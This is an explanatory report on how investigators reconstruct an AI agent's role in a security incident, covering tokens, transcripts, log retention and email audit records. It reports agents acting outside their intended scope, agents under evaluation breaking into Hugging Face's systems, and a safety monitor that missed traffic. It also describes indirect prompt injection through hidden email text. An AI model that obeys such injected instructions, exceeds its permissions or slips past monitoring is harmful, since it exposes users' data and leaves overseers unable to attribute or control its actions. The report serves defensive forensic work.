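# Reconstructing an AI agent's part in a security incident

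## Agents, their permissions and the questions an investigation must answer

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools and act on the results. A chatbot without tools can only return text, but an agent with access to a mailbox can search it, open messages and send new ones, often under the account of the person who set it up. When confidential files leave a company from such an account, investigators must work out whether the person, the agent or an outsider was responsible, because the account name is no longer enough to identify who did it.

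Digital forensics, the discipline of recovering and interpreting traces on computers, has only begun to deal with this. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) present what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant, the open-source program OpenClaw. They see the central difficulty as attribution, which means distinguishing what the agent did from what its user requested, knew or intended.

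### One request, from the user to the mailbox and back

Suppose a user types "summarise my inbox". The message goes first to the harness, the software around the model. The harness puts together everything the model will receive: the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, perhaps stored notes from earlier sessions, and a list of available tools with their descriptions.

The model has no connection to the mailbox. It can only return text, and here it returns a tool call, a structured request like "search mail, inbox folder, last 24 hours". The harness runs that request through a connector, the integration that gives the agent access to an outside service. The connector presents an access token, a credential that the identity system issues after someone approves the connection. The mail service checks the token, returns the matching messages and, depending on its settings, writes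 an entry in its own log.

The harness then adds the messages to the model's input and runs the model again. The model may request the full text of three of them, which requires another call through the connector. When the model returns a summary and no tool call, the loop stops and the harness shows the summary to the user.

Most of what an agent does leaves a trace. OpenClaw stores each tool call with the tool's name, its arguments and a unique identifier, and stores the result under the same identifier with a timestamp and an error flag. Both are kept in the session transcript, an ordered record of the session's messages, tool calls and results. The user sees much less. Gruber and Hilgert found that with some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final text, so a user can truthfully report seeing only a summary while the transcript on disk contains several other actions.

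The mail service logs requests, tokens and times, but not what the user typed. An investigator needs the transcript to see the conversation, and the service's log to avoid relying on the harness's record of what happened at the service.

Some sessions also start without a user. OpenClaw can run scheduled jobs, and its main agent can hand tasks to subagents, which are short-lived helpers that work under the main agent's authority. In those cases, no human request comes immediately before the action.

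### Two kinds of access

The name recorded beside an action depends largely on how the agent gained access to the service. Microsoft's identity platform, which controls access to mail and files in many organisations, distinguishes two kinds of access. Under delegated access, the software acts on behalf of a signed-in user and can reach only what that user can reach. Under application access, which Microsoft calls "app-only", the software acts under its own identity with no user signed in.

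The same permission can give much broader access as an application permission than as a delegated one. Microsoft's example is Files.Read.All, a permission to read all files. It covers only the files that the user can open when it is delegated, but every file in the organisation's tenant (its whole space on the service) when it is an application permission. Users can often consent to delegated access to their own data, while application access generally needs an administrator's approval. An employee may therefore have connected an agent to a mailbox without the security team hearing of it.

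Agents use both arrangements. In Microsoft's scheme for agent identities, an autonomous agent obtains application tokens, and an interactive agent called with a user token obtains user tokens. An agent acting for a user needs both its own authorization and the user's consent, but it then presents a user token to other services.

An agent's act can look like its user's because the service receives a credential that identifies the user, and it may record the user as the actor. *AI Agent Identity*, from the identity software vendor ZITADEL, explains the problem using a distinction in RFC 8693, an internet standard for exchanging tokens. With impersonation, the service cannot tell the agent from the user, whereas with delegation the token identifies the user in one field and the agent acting on the user's behalf in another. These terms can mislead, because access that an administrator knows as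 "delegated" can still rest on a token that identifies only the user.

The user's identity can also be missing. CrowdStrike's *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments* points out that when the identity system issues a token to the agent itself, the common token format has no place for the user whom the agent serves. Microsoft warns that its audit logs do not distinguish agent identities by default, and that actions by user accounts created for agents appear as user actions.

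Delegated access matters most when someone other than the user is directing the agent. This can happen through indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content, such as an email, that an agent reads while doing another task. The model receives the user's request and the email's text as parts of one input, and it may follow the email's instructions as though the user had given them. tianpan.co's *The OAuth Scope Your Agent Inherited When On-Behalf-Of Quietly Became Act-As* (2026), a personal blog post, describes a hypothetical case in which an agent summarising an email carries out an instruction hidden in it, the audit log lists the user as the author of the action, and the inquiry begins as a personnel review. Each step follows from the way user tokens work.

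### Incident response, and how often agents are involved

Many organisations follow incident response guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2025 version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), takes its definition of an incident from a US statute. The definition covers an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, and also a violation of law or security policy, or an imminent threat of one. An agent with a valid token can therefore cause an incident by breaking a policy. The guidance divides the work into six Functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are continuous preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response. Lessons from all six feed an Improvement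 category within Identify, and staff should often share them as soon as they emerge. The 2012 version used a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. NIST dropped that model because incidents had become frequent and recovery now often takes weeks or months. Reconstructing an agent's actions falls mostly under Respond, but it depends on whether somebody switched on logging beforehand and how long each service keeps its logs.

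Nobody has a good figure for how common agent incidents are. Most of the numbers come from companies that sell agent security. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 65% of respondents reported an agent-related incident in the past year. The vendor Token Security paid for and helped design that survey, which was conducted online in January 2026 with 418 IT and security professionals. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) gives 52%, based on a survey by Gravitee, which sells agent management software, of 900 senior technology leaders in the UK and US. An earlier Gravitee figure, in a press release on CIO Dive (2026), was 88%, but it counted firms that had "experienced or suspected" an incident. The wording may account for much of the difference.

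*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a third vendor-backed survey, which had a narrower focus. Enterprise Management Associates questioned 202 enterprise technology and security leaders for Cequence Security. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the organisations, and 29% reported a measurable impact. The 29% figure is probably closer to what most people mean by an incident.

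DSIT's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey*, the British government's official study, drew a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses in late 2025. Only 43% of businesses reported a cyber breach or attack of any kind, according to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026), so agent incidents alone are unlikely to affect more than half of all firms. The vendors' respondents probably come from larger organisations that already run many agents. As another partial check, more than 20% of the 602 breached organisations worldwide in IBM (2026) reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, a category much wider than agents.

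The surveys also asked whether firms could reconstruct what an agent had done, and the answers varied with the question. Only one in eight of Gravitee's respondents could comprehensively reconstruct an agent's actions from 30 days earlier. In the survey for Cequence, just over 46% could not easily produce a complete 30-day audit trail, which suggests that about half believed they could. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% said they could see how their AI systems reach data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

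### Four questions

People usually ask first, "Did the AI do it?" This combines four questions that each need their own evidence: whether an agent was present, whether it performed the act, whether the harm depended on it, and who or what directed it.

Investigators establish whether an agent was present by checking whether one had the opportunity to act. The evidence is a consent record or connector that gave an agent access to the affected account, agent software on the user's machine, or a session that was open at the time. A company's own list of agents is weak evidence that none was present, since 82% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents had discovered previously unknown agents within the past year. Sometimes the harm is public before anyone has established that agents were present. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,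 while under evaluation. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI linked its agents to it on 20 July.

To show that an agent performed the act, an investigator looks for a tool call in the session transcript and a matching entry in the log of the service that carried it out. The match matters because the harness usually produces the transcript itself. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a working draft on internet standards, describes the faithfulness of such records as a newly urgent question. Evidence that an agent was present does not show that it took part. In the Hugging Face case, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board during the evaluation, and that roughly 700 of them went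 on to take part in the attack. The investigators could not identify any part in the attack for the other 500 or so.

To judge whether the harm depended on the agent, the investigator has to work out what would have happened without it, which no log entry records. This means looking for other routes to the same harm, such as a second copy of the data, another program or a person already doing the same thing. If the inputs survive, rerunning the agent in isolation with one element removed can help.

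To establish direction, investigators need a record of what reached the agent before it acted: the user's messages, a scheduled job, stored notes, and the text of the emails it opened. This is often the least complete part of the file. Goli argues that without a record of where those inputs came from, investigators can reconstruct what an agent did but cannot reliably establish what influenced it. Gruber and Hilgert therefore include "indeterminate" among the possible findings.

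For example, an accounts clerk connects an agent to a work mailbox, with permission to read and send. At 09:14, a message containing the company's supplier list goes from the clerk's account to an outside address. The consent record shows that the agent had access to the mailbox, but the clerk also had it open in a browser and could have sent the message by hand. The agent's transcript contains a send call at 09:14, and the message identifier in the call's result matches the one in the mail service's log, so the agent sent the message.

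The mail log also records a forwarding rule that an intruder with a stolen password had created the week before. At 08:50 that Tuesday, the rule had forwarded a colleague's email containing the same list to the same address. The outsider already had the list, so the disclosure did not depend on the agent. Without the rule, the disclosure would have depended on the agent, but the clerk's role would still be unclear, because either the clerk or one of the emails in the inbox may have told the agent to send the list. The mail service's entry for the sent message could look the same in both cases.

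## Preserving the evidence before it expires

The finding that the clerk's agent sent the 09:14 message holds only if both the transcript and the mail service's log survive. Some of an agent's records last for months, but others can disappear within an hour, and a responder can accidentally delete some by restarting the agent.

### What to collect first

A long-standing rule in digital forensics, the order of volatility, is to collect first whatever will disappear soonest. For an agent like OpenClaw, the session transcript is the most informative record but comes only third in this order.

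The first records to preserve are the short-lived run records. OpenClaw keeps a small registry of its subagents that lists each one's task, start time and end time. Gruber and Hilgert found that, depending on a cleanup setting, the software deletes an entry either as soon as the subagent finishes or after a deadline, by default 60 minutes after creation. If the clerk's agent had handed the 09:14 message to a subagent created that minute, the entry could have been gone by 10:15. The subagent's transcript often stays on disk, so the loss is rarely total, but the registry helps when the session records are incomplete.

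The machine's working memory also belongs in this first group. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine memory in their own tests, but they compared their results with an earlier study by Walker and colleagues of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents. AutoGen kept its conversations only in memory. With an agent built that way, capturing memory before the program stops may be the only way to recover the conversation from the machine.

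Runtime logs, the program's notes on its own operation, come second. They list the tools available to the model during a run and contain a second record of tool calls to check against the transcript. OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours, but only when the logger starts or someone changes its configuration, so an old log may survive for days on an agent that nobody restarts. By Thursday morning, restarting the clerk's agent would delete Tuesday's log, and so would raising the logging level to see more detail. Switching off the machine can also erase the logs, because they are stored in the system's temporary directory, which Debian 13, the version of Linux used in the tests, keeps in memory by default.

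Investigators can collect transcripts third because OpenClaw sets no age limit on them, but they should still do it soon because the transcripts change whenever the agent runs.

Stored memory and configuration come fourth. They don't expire either, but later activity overwrites them. OpenClaw does not save the complete input it assembled for the model, so investigators have to approximate it from the notes and settings in force at the time. If the user edits one of those notes in an ordinary text editor, the transcript does not record the edit. Older copies of the main settings file often survive beside the current one, and investigators should collect those too.

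Connector logs are fifth. The outside service holds them, usually for weeks or months, and nothing done on the agent's machine can alter them. The export should include the consent record for the agent's access, since a later account cleanup may delete that record.

The model provider's records come last because they take the longest to obtain. They may include the text sent to the model and its responses, and obtaining them can require a request from the account owner or a court order. But the request to preserve them should go out in the first hour, since only the provider can suspend its own deletion.

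If the agent runs on a virtual machine, a snapshot that includes memory captures everything on the host at one instant, so the order of the first four hardly matters. The order matters most when someone has to copy files by hand from a running laptop.

### How long each record lasts

The OpenClaw periods below come from Gruber and Hilgert's analysis of a February 2026 version. The others are defaults that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI published in 2025. OpenClaw's code changes quickly, providers revise their defaults, and contracts can override them, so an investigator should confirm each period before relying on it.

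| Record | Default period | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw subagent registry | 60 minutes after creation | A cleanup setting can remove entries on completion |
| OpenClaw runtime logs | 24 hours, with deletion at the next start or logging change | Switching off a machine that keeps temporary files in memory |
| OpenClaw transcripts | No set limit | Further use adds to them; deleting a session only renames the file |
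| OpenClaw memory and settings | No set limit | The agent or user can overwrite them |
| Microsoft Entra sign-in logs | 7 days on the free tier, 30 days on paid tiers | Export to the customer's own storage |
| Microsoft 365 audit log | 180 days | A premium licence extends the main services to one year |
| Google Workspace audit logs | Six months for most types | Export to the customer's own storage |
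| OpenAI API inputs and outputs kept for abuse monitoring | Up to 30 days | A zero-retention agreement, or a legal duty to keep them |

Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider agrees not to store the customer's inputs and outputs after processing them. Businesses with confidential data ask for these agreements, which may leave the harness's transcript as the only copy of the conversation. A later court order doesn't help. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, but the order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements.

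*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated misuse monitoring. An investigator who hears that a provider monitored the account should therefore still ask whether it kept any text.

### Stopping the agent without losing the records

An agent that is still sending files has to stop, but the quickest ways to stop it tend to damage the evidence. Ending the program discards whatever it held in memory, and restarting OpenClaw triggers the log cleanup. Switching off the machine can also erase the temporary directory.

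Pausing a virtual machine preserves its memory and disk and stops the agent from acting. Records' expiry deadlines keep running during the pause, however. If the team resumes the machine two hours later, OpenClaw may immediately remove subagent records that survived the pause, so the team has to copy them before resuming it. Pausing also leaves the agent's access tokens valid, so an intruder who has stolen one can keep using it from elsewhere.

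Revoking the tokens cuts off the access they gave without changing anything on the agent's machine. It may not take effect at once, because many services accept an access token until it expires, often for about an hour. The agent also keeps running, so it will record failed calls and may try another tool that still works. An administrator in a hurry may well also delete the agent's registration or the user's account. Unlike revocation, deletion can remove the records that show what access the agent had.

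Isolating the host means cutting its network connections while leaving it switched on. This preserves memory and disk and usually halts the agent, since most agents need to reach a model on someone else's servers. Scheduled jobs may keep starting and failing, which adds entries to the transcripts and logs. If the machine was sending copies of its logs to a central store, isolation stops that as well. If the agent runs entirely on a provider's servers, the customer has no host to isolate.

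Deleting the session is the worst choice, because some products may erase the conversation or start a countdown to erasing it. In OpenClaw, deletion leaves the transcript's contents in place, adds a "deleted" label and the time to its filename, and removes the session from the index.

While files are still leaving, responders should usually revoke the tokens first and note the time, because this limits the harm and does little damage to the evidence. They should then pause or isolate the machine before copying the evidence. If the harm is already over, they have time to take the snapshot first.

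Official guidance published in October 2026 also lists evidence collection before shutdown. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents involving what the agencies call super intelligence agents. Practice 5 asks organisations to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and practice 6 asks them to mitigate and shut down undesired activity. gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) summarises the two as a sequence, with "then" between them. That reading goes a little too far if it means letting harm continue while someone copies files, because the agencies want organisations to apply the practices continuously throughout an incident, and practice 1 calls for mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate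 an agent once someone detects a problem.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. They cover "uninstructed" actions. An action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed, even though the instruction came from an attacker. If a hidden line in an email told the clerk's agent to send the supplier list, the case would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, not what the agencies call a control incident. Investigators can't tell which kind of incident they have until they know what directed the agent, so they have to collect evidence the same way in both cases.

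The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that an organisation discards after one task. This preventive measure limits what an agent can carry over from one task to the next, but it works against practice 5 because the local records are lost with the machine unless they are exported first.

### Why investigators should not question the live agent

Asking a live agent "why did you send that list?" in its chat window alters the evidence in several ways.

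Questioning the agent adds the question and answer to the transcript and causes the harness to start a new run. To answer, the agent may search the mailbox again, which adds entries to the mail service's log, possibly under the clerk's name. If the email that misled it is still in the inbox, the agent may reread the hidden instruction and act on it. In a long session, the extra text can also cause the harness to replace earlier parts of the model's input with a summary.

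Questioning the agent can also change its memory. OpenClaw adds to a daily notes file when a user asks it to remember something, and its standing instructions are to read the two most recent daily files at the start of a session. An investigator's remark that "this looks like a data leak" could end up in those notes and influence the agent's later answers. OpenClaw sometimes also keeps a report of which files went into the model's input, but the report may cover only the latest state, so one new question can replace the version from the incident.

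The investigator also cannot predict these changes and subtract them afterwards, because the same action can leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical actions under fixed conditions, a request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and at other times edited a file of periodic tasks.

An agent's own account of what it did is weaker evidence than it seems. The model composes the account from whatever the harness supplies when it is asked, so the account is new text rather than a memory of the incident. It may still be a useful lead, but investigators who want one should secure the original first and then question an isolated copy. If somebody has already questioned the live agent, the team should record the time and exact wording of the questions, so that nobody later mistakes the resulting activity for part of the incident.

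### Making copies that others can check

A copy is useful as evidence only if someone else can confirm that it has not changed. Investigators use a hash for this, a short string calculated from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string. The investigator calculates the hash when taking the copy and stores it separately. Anyone can later recalculate the hash from the copy and compare it with the stored one.

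A matching hash shows that the copy hasn't changed since it was first hashed, but not that the record was accurate when the harness wrote it or that nobody edited it before collection. A live transcript also keeps growing, so its hash will soon differ from the copy's even without tampering. Hashing a snapshot, or files from an already paused machine, avoids this problem.

Copying or opening a file can alter evidence. A file's modification time helps show which version of a note the agent had during the incident, but a careless copy may replace it with the current time. OpenClaw keeps part of its memory in an SQLite database, which can hold recent changes in a companion file. Opening the database in a normal viewer may merge the two. Examiners therefore read a disk through a write blocker, a device or program that allows read commands and blocks all others, and they work on a second copy while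 the first stays sealed. For cloud records, Microsoft advises keeping evidence in immutable storage, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file for a set period.

The chain of custody is the written record of who collected each item, when, from which machine or account, by what method, and who has held it since. NIST's *Incident Response* refers responders to separate guides on this and on preserving digital evidence. For an export from a mail service, the record should include the exact search, the date range, the time zone and the number of results, because results cut off at a limit without warning look just like complete ones. The export should be in the service's own data format where possible. A screenshot is easier to read, but it usually lacks the identifiers that link a tool call to the message it sent.

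### What must already be running

Preservation can't recover a record that nobody made. Gruber and Hilgert list the lack of robust forensic readiness measures among the risks to future investigations of agents, and most of the remedies have to be in place before the incident.

The most useful measure is to copy the agent's transcripts and runtime logs continuously to a separate system that the agent can't write to freely. The copy remains available after the 24-hour deletion, the loss of the machine, or an attempt by the agent or an intruder to edit the originals. Dated copies of the memory and settings files would also show what was in the agent's notes on a given day, including changes the user made by hand. The administrator should check that the service's auditing covers the mailboxes the agent can reach and that the licence keeps the entries long enough. The three US agencies also recommend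 sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, which can give investigators a record that the harness did not produce.

Firms should test that these preservation measures work. Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026) links to the site's account of a monitoring gap at OpenAI. In March 2026, OpenAI estimated that its safety monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic. Outside testers later estimated that the monitor had probably missed about 10% of the eligible internal traffic from May to July. Monitoring is not the same as logging, but a firm can be just as wrong about what its logs cover, and it will usually find out during an investigation. A simple test is to have the agent send one harmless message and then try to find every record of it.

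In the European Union, the AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically (Article 12). Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would start on 2 August 2026 for most of these systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a firm should check the amended text before relying on the original date. An assistant that only summarises a clerk's mail would probably not count as high-risk, and its logs would last only as long as the firm chose to keep them.

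### The cost of keeping full logs

A complete record of an agent's work is also valuable to attackers. In October 2026, Warp, which makes an environment for directing coding agents, disclosed a breach that exposed users' agent traces and telemetry. Warp's founder and chief executive, Zach Lloyd, described an "active and narrow-banded exploitation of a vendor in Warp's infrastructure" in a statement that Bot Mutiny quotes from the news site BleepingComputer. He said the company had detected it within hours and estimated that "roughly 1% of Warp users may have been impacted". Warp's website lists at least 800,000 users, so about 8,000 people may have been affected if the percentage refers to the same group.

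The company has not said whether the exposed data included source code, prompts or credentials. *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой* (Antipov, 2026) also reports that the company has brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and law enforcement but has not yet released technical details. The seriousness of the breach depends on what the traces contain. A trace with only times and tool names reveals working habits, whereas one with full tool results can contain every document the agent opened.

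Leaked credentials do the most immediate damage. A week earlier, the coding platform OpenCode told users that a breach had exposed their stored keys for outside AI providers. It affected about 1.4% of users, some of whom faced unauthorised charges of up to $1,700. Forensic copies carry the same risk, because the OpenClaw directory that an investigator needs to copy also holds provider keys and messaging credentials. The team should replace those keys once the copy is safe, encrypt the copy, and give most readers a version with the secrets removed.

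Keeping less text would reduce the exposure, but it would limit what investigators can find. Times, tool names and message identifiers are often enough to show that an agent sent a message, but not who or what directed it. A sensible compromise is to keep the identifiers for a year or more and the full text for a shorter period, in a separate store that few people can open. That shorter period still has to be longer than the firm usually takes to notice an incident.

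## What email evidence shows and what it misses

To examine a suspect mailbox, investigators usually read the message's source and headers, check the sender's domain, trace the delivery, look for inbox rules, review sign-ins and search the mailbox's audit log. This method grew out of phishing and stolen-password cases, and Microsoft's guidance on compromised email accounts still centres on the user's account and credentials. In the accounts clerk's case, the method would soon find the intruder's forwarding rule. The 09:14 message is harder to investigate, because the agent had permission to use the mailbox and sent the message in the normal way.

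### The message and its headers

An email's source is the full text the mail system transmitted, including parts a mail program doesn't display. Investigators read it to learn where a message came from and how it travelled. Each server that handles the message adds a "Received" line above the existing ones, so the route reads from bottom to top. A sender can forge the lower lines, so investigators rely on the ones their own organisation's servers added.

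The source also contains the Message-ID, an identifier that the sending system normally assigns. Delivery and audit records include the same ID, so it is the best way to link them. The envelope sender, the address that servers use for delivery, can differ from the "From" address on the screen. Google's *Gmail log events*, the reference page for Gmail's audit log, lists a separate field for each.

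The email a person sees may not match what an agent's model receives. An email can contain text in a tiny font, or in white on a white background, that a person won't notice but that software will extract with the rest. ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) describes text of this kind in one of the two research findings discussed below. Neither a screenshot nor the clerk's honest statement that an email looked ordinary can therefore show that it was harmless. The investigator should decode every part of the source and compare the plain-text version with the formatted one, since many emails contain both and a connector may use either.

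Even an email's source doesn't show what reached the model, because the harness may shorten a long message, discard the formatting or leave out attachments. If the source contains hidden instructions, the email may have directed the agent, but investigators need the session transcript or the model provider's copy of the input to show that the agent received them.

### Sender authentication

Three checks help a receiving server decide whether a message really came from the domain it claims, such as the part of an address after the @ sign:

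- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) compares the server that delivered the message with a list, published by the envelope sender's domain, of servers allowed to send its mail.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) verifies a digital signature over the body and selected headers, using a key that the signing domain publishes.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) passes if SPF or DKIM has passed for a domain that matches the visible "From" address. The domain's owner can also publish what receivers should do with failures.

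The clerk's 09:14 message would pass all three checks if the company had set them up properly. The agent sent it through the company's mail service, so it left through the same servers as the clerk's other mail and with the same signature. The checks identify a domain, so they can't distinguish two employees of one company, let alone a person and an agent using the same account.

An incoming email with hidden instructions can also pass the authentication checks, so a pass is not evidence that the content is safe for an agent to read. Anyone can register a domain and configure the checks correctly, and an intruder who takes over a supplier's real mailbox can send mail that passes as the supplier's.

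If a DKIM signature covers the whole body and still verifies, the hidden text was in the message when the signing domain sent it. This matters if someone suggests that an administrator or the agent altered the email.

Legitimate messages can fail these checks, because forwarding often breaks SPF and a mailing list that adds a footer can break DKIM. But if a message in the clerk's name fails all three checks and the mailbox has no record of sending it, an outsider probably forged the address, and neither the clerk nor the agent was involved.

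### Delivery, rules and sign-ins

A delivery trace, which Microsoft calls message trace, shows whether a message arrived, when, and who else received it. Microsoft planned to retire an older reporting service for message trace on 8 April 2026, so a team that relies on saved scripts should check that they still work.

The trace ends at the mailbox, so it doesn't show whether a person or an agent later opened the message. Google notes that Gmail doesn't support agent details in delivery events. The trace also covers only email, so it misses data that an agent sends out through a web request.

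Investigators check inbox rules to find out whether someone has set the mailbox to forward, move or delete messages automatically. By default, Microsoft logs when the mailbox's owner, a delegate or an administrator adds, removes or changes a rule. In the clerk's case, that entry would show when the intruder added the rule. Forwarding can also be set for the whole mailbox, and investigators have to check that setting separately.

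An agent can forward email automatically without a forwarding rule. For example, it might have a scheduled task to read new invoices each morning and send them to an outside address. The instruction is then in the harness's schedule or stored notes, so email may have been forwarded automatically even if the list of rules is empty.

Sign-in logs help establish who used an account, when and from where. According to the blog Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, Microsoft's identity system, Entra ID, creates sign-in entries for users, applications and agents. However, an agent can use a token it obtained earlier, so there may be no new sign-in by the clerk near 09:14. The next step is to check the consent and token records.

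The network address can also be misleading. Microsoft warns that for some services the recorded address may belong to a trusted application acting for the user, not to the user's device. *What Did the Attacker Read?* (2025), a guide by incident responders at the security firm NVISO, describes a mock case in which a team suspects an intruder after a login from an unfamiliar address in an unusual place. A newly connected agent running in a provider's data centre could produce much the same pattern, so investigators should find out who owns the address before calling the login an attack.

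### How Microsoft records an agent's reading

Microsoft's main record of email being read is an audit event called MailItemsAccessed, which is meant to show which emails an intruder may have seen. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) describes how Microsoft used these events to identify victims in 2023, when hackers backed by the Chinese state got into US government mailboxes. Microsoft searched for events with unexpected application identifiers. Only customers with a premium licence had these logs at the time, but Microsoft has since extended them to its standard business licences.

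The event has two forms. A bind record covers access to individual messages and lists each one's Message-ID. A sync record shows that a whole folder was copied to a computer and names only the folder. Microsoft creates sync records only for desktop versions of Outlook, but the event covers all the usual mail protocols, including the web interface that connectors commonly use. An agent that reads mail through a connector should therefore leave bind records.

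These records don't always show when a message was opened or whether the model read it. Microsoft combines all bind operations within two minutes into one record with a count. In NVISO's example, four messages share a record that lists an identifier and a size for each, but no individual times. If the clerk's agent opened five emails at 09:12, the log might not show which it opened last. Microsoft also creates a record when a program retrieves a message, even if there is no sign that anyone read it, and the harness may have fetched a message but passed only its subject line to the model.

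Email logs can omit repeated reads. Microsoft drops duplicate bind records for the same message within an hour unless a property such as the network address, client or session differs. Suppose the agent opened a suspicious email during a scheduled run at 08:58 and again at 09:12. If those properties matched, only the 08:58 record would remain, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the agent hadn't looked at the email just before sending the list.

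The audit log for a heavily used mailbox can be incomplete. According to Microsoft's *Investigate compromised email accounts using Purview Audit (Premium)*, the audit service stops recording MailItemsAccessed events for 24 hours once a mailbox has generated more than 1,000 such records in less than a day. This throttling affects bind records but not sync records, and Microsoft says it affects less than 1% of mailboxes. CISA treats throttling as a possible sign of misuse, but an agent working through years of correspondence might also trigger it. Microsoft's newer guide to the event no longer mentions the limit, but it may still apply, so investigators should still check the IsThrottled field.

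NVISO's responders check for throttling first, then sync records, then bind records. If they find throttling, they assume the intruder could have read the entire mailbox. This is a sensible way to estimate how much data an incident exposed, but it doesn't help identify what directed an agent, because it shows only that the agent could have read a particular email during the missing 24 hours.

The mailbox log doesn't record all reading. Once Outlook has copied a folder to a laptop, an agent on that laptop could search the copy without contacting the mail service, and Microsoft can't audit that activity. An assistant may also answer from a search index, a prepared copy of the text that makes searching faster, without opening the original message at that moment. A lookup in an index may therefore not produce a MailItemsAccessed entry. For its own assistant, Copilot, Microsoft keeps separate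 audit records that list the emails and files used in an interaction.

Searches have their own event, which records the query text. CISA recommends it for understanding an intruder's intentions, but it is off by default and covers searches that a person makes in Outlook or the Windows 10 mail app. That description doesn't include searches through a connector, so if the clerk's agent first searched for "supplier list", the query would probably appear only in the transcript. Enabling the event also stops Microsoft from automatically adding new default events for the mailbox's owner.

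Before treating a missing record as evidence that nothing happened, the team has to confirm that logging was on. In past incidents, NVISO has often found the unified audit log, which collects these events, switched off, although Microsoft has supposedly enabled it by default since 2019. An administrator can also exempt a user from mailbox auditing. The AuditEnabled property can't confirm that a mailbox is being audited, because it displays "True" whatever the actual setting. Retention is also uncertain. Microsoft's page on mailbox auditing gives only 90 days for these records, half the audit log's usual period, so a team investigating an older incident should run a test search early.

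### Fields that identify the client

Several fields in Microsoft's records help distinguish the clerk's browser from an agent. ClientInfoString describes the mail program or browser. AppId identifies the application that acted on the user's behalf, ClientAppId identifies the service that made the original request, and SessionId groups actions from one session. In late 2024, Microsoft added application details to records from one of its older mail interfaces and said it would fill in the calling application more consistently (Microsoft, 2024). But these fields are optional in Microsoft's published format, so a record without an AppId doesn't show that a person acted.

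AppId is usually the most useful of these fields, but it identifies a registered application, which many users and sessions may share. An agent that operates the clerk's browser is even harder to detect because it may look like the browser in all of these fields.

In a mailbox audit, the sign-in type "Delegate" means someone with permission to use another person's mailbox, such as an assistant who manages a director's email, not an agent with delegated access. An agent that acts as the clerk in the clerk's own mailbox should appear as "Owner", the same type as the clerk. The SendOnBehalf event also relates to a mailbox permission between users, so an agent working on the clerk's behalf wouldn't normally trigger it.

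A field's contents can also differ from its documentation. Microsoft defines ActorInfoString as the name of the cloud environment, but NVISO found detailed client information there and used it to spot a second version of Outlook on one account. Investigators should check what a field contains in their own export, preferably by comparing it with the record of a harmless test action by the same agent.

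Gmail's log identifies some agents more directly. It has a true-or-false field called "By an agent" and fields for the agent's name, identifier and product. It can also record the name of the application that acted and its OAuth client ID, the identifier under which the application obtained access. Google (2023) lists the client types as web, iOS, Android, IMAP, POP3 and API. The API type covers programs that use Google's programming interface.

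Email reads by Gemini, Google's own assistant, became easier to find in autumn 2025. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced a "message content accessed" log entry for each time Gemini accesses Gmail messages for a user. The entry lists "API" as the client type and Gemini as the application. Google rolled the entries out over several weeks, so the lack of an entry from before the rollout finished is weak evidence that Gemini did not access a message.

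The announcement mentions only Gemini, and the only product Google's documentation names for the agent fields is Workspace Studio, its tool for building automated workflows. An event marked "By an agent: false" could therefore still have come from another company's agent, and the application name and client ID are better evidence of that. Google's search page shows only the last seven days unless the investigator changes the dates, and a search for a renamed user's new address won't find events under the old one.

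### What a sending record establishes

Microsoft designed its Send event to identify messages sent from a compromised account. The event records the time sent, client, network address, subject, Message-ID, and attachment names and sizes. It doesn't include the body, which investigators can retrieve by searching for the Message-ID. Gmail also logs sending, with the client and application fields described above.

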